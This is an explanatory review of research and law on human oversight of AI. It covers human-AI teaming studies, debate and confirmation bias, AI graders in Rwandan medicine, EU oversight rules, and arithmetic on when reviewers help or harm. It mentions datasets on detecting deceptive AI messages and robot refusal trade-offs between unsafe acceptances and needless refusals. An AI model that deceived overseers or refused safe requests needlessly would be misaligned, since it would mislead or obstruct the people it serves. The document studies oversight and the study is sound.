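Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. The arguments neither helped nor hurt them significantly. The group may have ignored them, as they were twice as long as the next longest form of help.

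The size of the team's advantage is uncertain, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they scored the team. Practice may also explain part of the final rise to 91.3 per cent, since earlier participants could join that round. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1. The team then reached 90.3 per cent without showing raters any evidence, and evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

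### Eight harder sets of questions

Rishub Jain also led the October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which tested whether this success extends to other kinds of oversight. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, covering facts, reasoning, deception, unsafe actions, fairness and users' preferences. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. They compared the human answers with answers from two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

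People were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. At least one of them was right on 78.0 per cent, the highest score possible from choosing between their answers. People's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. A second AI model therefore did not fully replace human raters.

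The 78 per cent ceiling probably exaggerates what a real team could achieve. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent and rejected several on which AI was nearly perfect. The ceiling also counts lucky guesses. If a person and an AI both guess on yes-or-no questions, at least one of them will be right 75 per cent of the time, but nobody could know which one to believe. On a set that asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, people scored 46.9 per cent and Sonnet 46.6, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of the apparent room for improvement there may be luck.

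The researchers tried two forms of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | People right, all questions | People right where the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
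| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on questions the AI got right but corrected far fewer of its errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, the highest accuracy the team could have reached with a perfect routing rule fell from 78 to about 72 per cent.

Sonnet's list often included the right answer, but raters rarely chose it when Sonnet favoured another. In those cases, they chose correctly from the list only 11 per cent of the time on questions about deception and 16 per cent on questions about users' preferences. They could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its reasons may have persuaded them. The problem with Gemini's subtasks was different. Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the answers itself on questions about cultural knowledge, which left people mostly reviewing its work.

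Shi and colleagues recruited people for each form of help separately and have no record of assigning them at random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain some of the fall in corrections. Still, the pattern matches the results of trials in which researchers planted errors in AI advice to doctors.

The researchers tested routing across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, AI model and form of help. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test questions, the combinations averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. A common problem was that the AI was confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks for a robot, people could have corrected 39 errors that one rule left alone because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

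### Fairness, preferences and harm

One of the eight datasets concerned fairness and another concerned users' preferences. The fairness set tests whether someone knows when to treat groups differently, with answers drawn from legislation and medical sources. For example, a question might be whether a medical guideline gives different advice to men and women. Each item in the preference set has two chatbot replies, and the task is to pick the one the original user preferred.

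| Test set | People alone | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (58 questions) | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| Preferences (412 questions) | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |

Both kinds of help raised people's accuracy on the fairness set by more than 30 points, the largest gains in the study. But people with help only matched Gemini and scored well below Sonnet, so this was augmentation without complementarity. The set is small, and only 13 people answered it without help. Since the answers came from published sources, people may have gained mainly by learning what the rules were. Their higher scores are not evidence that they became better at deciding what is fair in cases the rules don't cover.

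On the preference set, nobody did much better than guessing, and the human raters were no better than the AI models at predicting what users want. Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary in oversight partly because they are, by definition, the authorities on human preferences. That is a good reason to ask users what they want, but a weaker reason to hire raters to predict what other users want.

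The researchers had also removed earlier parts of the conversations, which made the preferences harder to predict. In one example, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether they resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three raters who worked without help. Both models chose the other reply, and their explanations treated the film as irrelevant. All six raters who had help agreed with the models. Without the earlier conversation, neither those raters nor the models could tell whether the film was relevant.

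The robot tasks also involved a value judgement, because refusing more requests can make a robot safer but less useful. On tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. Using people's answers instead of Sonnet's would therefore have led to 46 fewer unsafe acceptances and 14 more needless refusals. That is an improvement unless a needless refusal is more than about three times as bad as an unsafe acceptance.

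Help from the AI made people less cautious. When a request spelled out an unsafe plan in detail, they recognised the danger 89.7 per cent of the time without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's subtasks. But with help, they were better at approving safe plans.

### Why the results differ

Routing worked on factual questions in both studies, even though their headline results differ. Shi and colleagues included a set of factual questions that people could answer by searching the web, much like the task at Google DeepMind. People scored 80.4 per cent on these questions and Sonnet scored 81.2 per cent, while each of three routing rules brought the team to between 85 and 86 per cent. But Gemini alone scored 89.2 per cent, so switching to a better model would have helped more than adding people to the weaker one.

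Routing works only if the AI's confidence is low where people are more accurate. This was true of the fact-checker but often isn't for other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Jain, found that GPT-5-mini's confidence on deception questions was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all the tasks, the best team scored 69.3 per cent and the AI alone 68.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so there was also less room for a team to improve on the AI's score.

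Shi and colleagues also fitted their routing rules to questions from several tasks at once. If people outperform the AI below 60 per cent confidence on one task and below 90 per cent on another, a single threshold will misroute some questions on at least one task. Jain and colleagues had only one task, so they could choose a threshold that suited it.

The studies also gave raters different kinds of help. Quotations from the web helped raters in the Google DeepMind study, but Shi and colleagues did not test evidence without answers. Their raters saw suggested answers, which had also caused over-reliance in the earlier study, and the AI models that made the suggestions could not search the web. On the factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points.

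Splitting up a task can also leave out the question it was meant to answer. Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-5-mini divided deception detection into subtasks, the subtasks were about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, instead of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. People who answered every subtask correctly would still not have checked for deception.

### Confirmation bias

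Some researchers hope to avoid over-reliance through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. They expect a false claim to be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can attack it. But a judge who already knows which answer the AI under review prefers may favour that side from the start.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined this problem in two experiments. They used questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told people that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions. In the first experiment, 192 people were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People who first read AI arguments for both answers did no better overall, but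 they did better on questions the AI got wrong. This gives some support for debate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. For one question, they had to choose which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both sentences began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", so looking up those words could not help a person choose between the sentences. But a person who looked them up and found that GPT-4 had translated them correctly might trust it more.

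A comparison group of ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI's answer. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the people who saw one. Their scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, so the average is uncertain, but it suggests that 20 minutes of independent research may work as well as spending the same time checking an AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues argue that hiding the AI's answer may not solve the problem if people can guess it. For example, a developer might ask staff to judge a debate about whether its new model is safe. The staff may lean towards "safe" before the debate begins because they know that the model's answer would be "safe", that it is usually right about other things and that their employer wants to release it. This is a plausible extension of the experiments, but the researchers did not test it directly.

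Other results are more favourable to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64 to 71 per cent after a debate but fell from 63 to 56 per cent after advice from a single AI. Among sceptics, debate had no significant advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate improved human judgements, but adding AI judges to a human jury did not significantly increase the benefit.

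Recchia and colleagues point out that earlier experiments whose results favoured debate compared it with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. A developer's model is usually right more often than that, so debate has to beat a much better adviser to be worth using.

### What AI graders missed in Rwanda

A developer could avoid human biases by having AI systems do all the grading. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI grading on answers to medical questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Each question had five answers from AI models and one from a local clinician. Six Rwandan clinicians and five AI graders scored about 3,000 answers on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm, fit with local conditions and bias against demographic groups.

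The best AI grader, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on only four criteria. GPT-5 generally graded too harshly and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently. A weighted average of several graders matched the clinicians on five criteria. Grading an answer cost about 12 cents with Claude, the most expensive of the AI graders, and $9.17 with a clinician.

All five AI graders missed demographic bias, giving nearly every answer full marks even though the clinicians found bias in some of them. Averaging the scores could not fix this, because the graders had all made the same mistake. For the same reason, a rule that sent answers to people when the graders disagreed would not have sent these.

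The clinicians were imperfect judges. They strongly favoured answers written by other clinicians, whereas most of the AI graders had little or no preference for answers from their own model family. Pairs of clinicians also set the human scores by discussing their differences until they roughly agreed, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an AI grader that disagrees with such a consensus may be right. That is less likely for demographic bias, because a grader that gives almost every answer full marks barely distinguishes between them. But the researchers tested each model with only one simple prompt, and more detailed instructions or newer models might produce better results.

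AI graders can do well when the criteria are clear. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI grader agreed with physicians 93.1 per cent of the time when sorting answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. Bias against a group may be harder to define in advance. For example, advice to travel to a distant hospital may look neutral to a grader who doesn't know which patients can't afford the journey.

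## Designing oversight that keeps a person in the loop

Clinicians in Rwanda noticed bias that five AI graders missed, so an institution can have good reasons to involve people even when AI is cheaper and mostly accurate. The law often requires it too. But requiring a person to oversee an AI system doesn't make her good at it, and as the system improves, her decisions to overrule it become more likely to do harm.

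### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The companies must enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it in any situation and stop it safely.

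For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on security cameras, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each catches 60 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 per cent of false matches will get past both, but one or the other will reject almost 10 per cent of true ones. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

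Article 14 does not apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that would help developers comply. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

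Developers therefore have no official standard for showing that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but testing whether overseers know when to press it requires an experiment with planted errors.

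*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the duty mainly on developers and doing too little about how design and working conditions cause automation bias. A developer can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour. Awareness is also weak protection, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still did much worse with flawed suggestions than with sound ones.

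Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Such decisions are allowed if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

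Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute. A clerk who approves 300 automated loan refusals in an hour spends only 12 seconds on each. UK law is more explicit. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, though courts must still work out what "meaningful" requires.

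In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their position in October 2026 but were still waiting for the European Parliament's, so Article 22 remained unchanged.

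### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that they give false security because they rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes, which people are unable to do. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the assumption that a person will correct it, and when she doesn't, she gets the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the algorithm.

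Later experiments mostly support Green's claim and suggest a more precise version of it. People catch some errors, but they are bad at telling which outputs to reject. In the knee MRI study, for example, radiologists rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

Working conditions can make human oversight less effective. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on Google's review of Gmail accounts, where overseers must get through many cases on a tight schedule. Yet human review remains the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

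Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, give evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency rather than the individual reviewer. A small county would find it hard to provide that evidence, because it may have too few cases to run its own trial and no assurance that results from elsewhere apply to its staff.

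### When a reviewer does more harm than good

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190 errors. To offset these, she must correct 190 of the AI's 500 errors, or 38 per cent.

Now suppose a better AI gets only 1 per cent wrong. The reviewer has 100 errors to catch, but if she still overrides 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds 198. Even if she catches all 100, the number of errors almost doubles.

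This changes if a missed error costs more than a wrong override. Let e be the AI's error rate, v the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides, c the share of errors she catches, and r the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a wrong override. She does more good than harm if

c > v(1 − e) / (re).

With v at 2 per cent, she must catch more than these shares of the AI's errors:

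| AI's error rate | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| 2% | 98% | 49% | 10% |
| 1% | Impossible | 99% | 20% |
| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

A hospital could reasonably set r at 10 or more for a system that looks for tumours, since missing one is much worse than ordering a needless scan. With a 1 per cent error rate, a reviewer would then be worth having if she caught more than a fifth of the errors. At 0.1 per cent, r would have to be about 20 to justify a perfect reviewer and about 40 to justify one who caught half the errors. These figures leave out the cost of her time, which the routing rule for content moderation included.

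The consequences of an override also depend on its direction. Changing "no tumour" to "possible tumour" leads to another scan, while the opposite change could leave a cancer untreated. The hospital could therefore let one radiologist order an extra scan on her own but require a second to agree before cancelling one.

Requiring a second person to approve every override can also help. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 of the 100 errors and makes 198 wrong overrides, and a colleague then approves 80 per cent of her correct overrides and 20 per cent of her wrong ones. The pair corrects 48 errors and adds about 40. Alone, the reviewer would have added a net 138 errors, but the pair removes about 8. That is a small gain for two people's work, so the hospital might do better to have them check fewer cases.

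A wrong override rate of 2 per cent may be optimistic, since the comparable rate in the knee MRI study was 20 per cent. But reviewers may override less as they see an AI improve, which would lower the break-even point. An institution needs to measure the rate again after each major update.

### The argument that doctors will worsen care

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla applied similar reasoning to medicine in the journal *JAMA*. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, can be set out in four steps:

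1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly while reliance on it threatens physicians' skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
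4. Physicians who check and correct AI on these tasks will therefore probably make care worse.

Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider that Neal Khosla runs. The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds the central claim of their *JAMA* essay plausible and replies that such conflicts of interest are common in the journal. The conflicts are a reason to check the essay's evidence, much of which comes from other researchers.

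Medical Economics describes several of the studies the essay cites. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians gave favourable ratings 97 per cent of the time to how Google's AMIE system drew out patients' complaints, and 50 per cent of the time to how human doctors did. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 16 per cent of a 302-case subset. In a 2023 trial, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those in ordinary care.

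Most of the evidence comes from simulations, as the essay acknowledges. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the claim "remains unproven" in real medicine. Emanuel agrees that AI needs real-world tests and blames the shortage of such tests partly on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment. A reader commenting on Prasad's post argues that a physician has nothing to correct in a written case, because an expert has already gathered and checked the facts, whereas in a clinic she may be the only one who notices that the record is wrong.

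Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, argues that doing well on measurable tasks does not guarantee better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Clinicians used the AI in that trial, so it provides little evidence about AI working alone, but its results are still a good reason to measure patients' health as well as doctors' answers.

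**Growing lead.** The studies of diagnosis described earlier clearly show that AI is improving rapidly. It is less certain that physicians are losing skill, since the main evidence is an observational study of endoscopists. If they are, that will create a separate problem. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, and those doctors will need practice.

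**Teams against AI alone.** The essay relies on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 health-care studies, and the average results of both support its claim. It also cites algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, doctors who overrule it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one. The last row of the table above supports his claim unless missed errors are very harmful.

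But nearly all of the meta-analysis concerns AI that advises people. Combining diagnoses made separately by doctors and an AI worked better than the AI alone, even though the AI was better than the doctors. Having people decide only the fact-checks on which the AI was unsure also beat an AI that was better than they were. The evidence against letting doctors veto every decision is therefore much stronger than the evidence against including them at all.

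The essay's comparison with chess has a similar weakness. By 2017, chess programs alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs. But a chess program has the whole board as input, while a medical AI may have no record that a patient has stopped taking his pills.

Parsons and Rodman accept that AI may become better at diagnosis but deny that following treatment guidelines is always right. According to UVA Research News, they point out that trials often leave out people with several illnesses or difficult circumstances, and that patients may want something other than what a trial measured. A doctor who departs from the guidelines for such a patient may be practising good medicine, even though researchers who scored her on following them would count it as an error.

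They also argue that someone must bear the risk of that decision. A clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently, and one who expects to see the patient again considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. This is plausible, but having something to lose can also distort decisions. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests her patient doesn't need. Albright likewise found that judges became more lenient when an algorithm's recommendation could shield them from blame.

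Parsons and Rodman add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it. By that standard, a doctor who approves an AI's plan after a glance does not own it. Their argument supports giving doctors time to discuss difficult choices with patients, but gives little support to having them sign off on every routine diagnosis.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. He may be right about what medicine is, but his argument does not address the claim that a doctor's corrections could make the diagnosis worse.

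*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many doctors in these experiments had never used advanced generative AI, so training might improve their results. It also calls for studies in live clinics. Until more are done, a hospital can make progress by testing specific jobs for its doctors instead of asking whether they belong in the loop in general.

### Five roles compared

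Gonzalez and colleagues include dividing up roles and evaluating them continuously among their principles for designing teams. A person can have at least five roles, and each fails in its own way:

| Role | What it needs | How failure shows | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Time for each case, information the AI lacks, few wrong overrides | Planted errors get through, or most overrides prove wrong | AI's output, time spent, final decision, reasons, later outcome |
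| Giving an independent second opinion | An answer before seeing the AI's, and a good way to settle disagreements | Disagreements dwindle, or the same side always wins | Both first answers with times, who settled the case and why |
| Taking escalated cases | AI confidence that is low where it errs, and people who do better on those cases | Random checks find many errors among the cases the AI kept | Confidence on every case, reason for escalation, results of random checks |
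| Auditing samples | Random selection, answers reached without seeing the AI's, power to change or stop the system | The same errors recur in later audits | How staff chose the sample, auditor's answer, action taken and when |
| Hearing appeals | Notice, reasons, an easy way to appeal, power to change decisions and rules | Groups that audits show the AI often wrongs rarely appeal | Who appeals, waiting time, result, whether staff reopened similar cases |

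The example of the AI that makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases gives a rough idea of how much each role can achieve. The other figures below are invented, so an institution would need to replace them with its own.

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or override each of an AI's 10,000 decisions, 5 per cent of which are wrong. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct decisions, 390 errors remain, of which she missed 200 and introduced 190. A high approval rate doesn't prove that she has stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 95 per cent of this AI's decisions. The institution can plant errors to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but it must remove them before they affect anyone.

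**Giving an independent second opinion.** Suppose an AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a person who judges the same cases independently is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 1,400 cases and both be wrong on 50. If a third person settles 80 per cent of the disagreements correctly, 330 errors remain. But the AI is right in 68 per cent of the disagreements, so a third person who does worse than that makes the arrangement less accurate than the AI alone. The arrangement also requires 11,400 human judgements, so it suits rare, serious decisions, or a trial period in which an institution wants to learn how often people and the AI make the same mistake.

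**Taking escalated cases.** Suppose the AI sends people the 1,000 cases on which it is least confident, and these include 300 of its errors. If people get 85 per cent of the 1,000 cases right, they leave 150 errors. The AI makes another 200 errors in the cases it keeps, for a total of 350. That is almost as good as the second opinion, with less than a tenth of the human work. But the AI decides the other 9,000 cases alone. Where those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22 appears to apply, so an EU institution would need one of the article's exceptions. A platform or hospital can also escalate cases by stakes, for example by sending people every proposed refusal of treatment.

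Auditing a sample of the AI's decisions corrects few errors directly, but it can reveal patterns that someone who sees one case at a time would miss, such as a higher error rate for one ethnic group. The sample must be large enough to include some errors. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a random sample of 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. Comparing error rates between groups takes far larger samples. Someone must also be required to act on the auditor's findings, or the audit won't reduce the harm.

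**Hearing appeals.** Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are wrongful refusals of a benefit and the rest are wrongful approvals. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and a panel corrects 90 per cent of their cases, it fixes 54 of the 500 errors. Nobody appeals against a wrongful approval, and many wrongly refused applicants may not know they can appeal or may be too ill to try. Green considers appeals after the event a weak safeguard. Appeals are more useful if the panel can reopen similar cases and change a bad rule, such as the slur list in the Kenyan "tugeges" case.

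An institution can combine these roles. For example, random audits can find the confident errors that escalation misses. A benefits office that also heard appeals could learn about facts missing from its records, which an auditor using those records would not discover. More roles are not always better, though, because if three people each assume that another will catch a mistake, none of them may look carefully.

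### Reasons for a person besides accuracy

A person can be worth including even if she does not reduce errors. Accountability, the reason institutions often give, does not require someone to approve each case. A hospital director could answer for choosing an AI system, setting its thresholds and acting on audits, and courts can make a hospital or developer pay damages. According to epocrates, regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human, and there is no payment category for care without a clinician. Hospitals may therefore keep a doctor in the loop for now, but lawmakers could change those rules and create a payment category.

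The right to be heard calls for a different arrangement. Suppose an agency cuts a woman's benefits because its records still list a job she lost last month. She needs to tell someone who can correct the decision. Even if the agency were right, she might reasonably want a person to listen before it takes away her income. An appeals officer can listen to her and correct the decision, but an official who approves a list of decisions without speaking to anyone does not protect this right. An AI could perhaps take her statement and correct the record faster, but whether that would count as being heard is a moral question that we can't settle by comparing error rates.

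A third reason is public consent. Emanuel told Southwick that people are more forgiving of deaths caused by humans than of deaths caused by machines. The public may therefore prefer human doctors and accept somewhat worse care, but people need the figures to make that choice knowingly. With the AI above, which errs in 1 per cent of cases, even a reviewer who caught every one of its errors would leave 98 more errors per 10,000 cases than the AI alone. A hospital could publish such estimates and, where practical, let each patient choose, since people who would prefer the AI also have a claim to decent care.

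### Blame without control

A person can end up taking responsibility for an AI's mistakes as well as her own. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team paired a human with either an AI or another person, and the description didn't indicate which member was at fault. Some participants imagined being the human in the team, and others judged someone else in that role.

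| Mistake and person judged | Responsibility, AI teammate | Responsibility, human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, oneself (first experiment) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Irresponsible lending, someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error, someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending, oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination, someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination, oneself (fourth experiment) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

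Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI, even when that meant blaming themselves. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which helped explain the difference. Their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain it.

The mistakes at the bank were imaginary, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance, so the results cannot show how a court or employer would assign blame. The results also seem to conflict with the military experiment in which cadets felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, but both findings may hold, because the cadets were making decisions while the bank participants were looking back on a harmful one. If so, a reviewer could feel less responsible while she works and receive more of the blame afterwards, which would be bad for both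 her and the people her decisions affect.

Blaming a human reviewer for an AI's mistakes is particularly unfair if she had little control over them. Suppose a loan officer must approve 200 AI decisions in a six-hour day and is held responsible for all of them. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do only 60. Her manager has set a workload that leaves at least 140 cases without a proper check.

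The bank could reduce the reviewer's workload, or tell her which 60 cases to check and record the rest as automated. It should also let her stop the system when she sees a pattern of errors, and not penalise her for overriding it more often than her colleagues do unless her overrides prove worse. If she has to write a reason only when she disagrees with the AI, approving will always be quicker, so the bank could also ask for brief reasons on a random sample of approvals. The log should include how much time she had for each case and who set the quota, because otherwise an investigator may find only that she clicked "approve".
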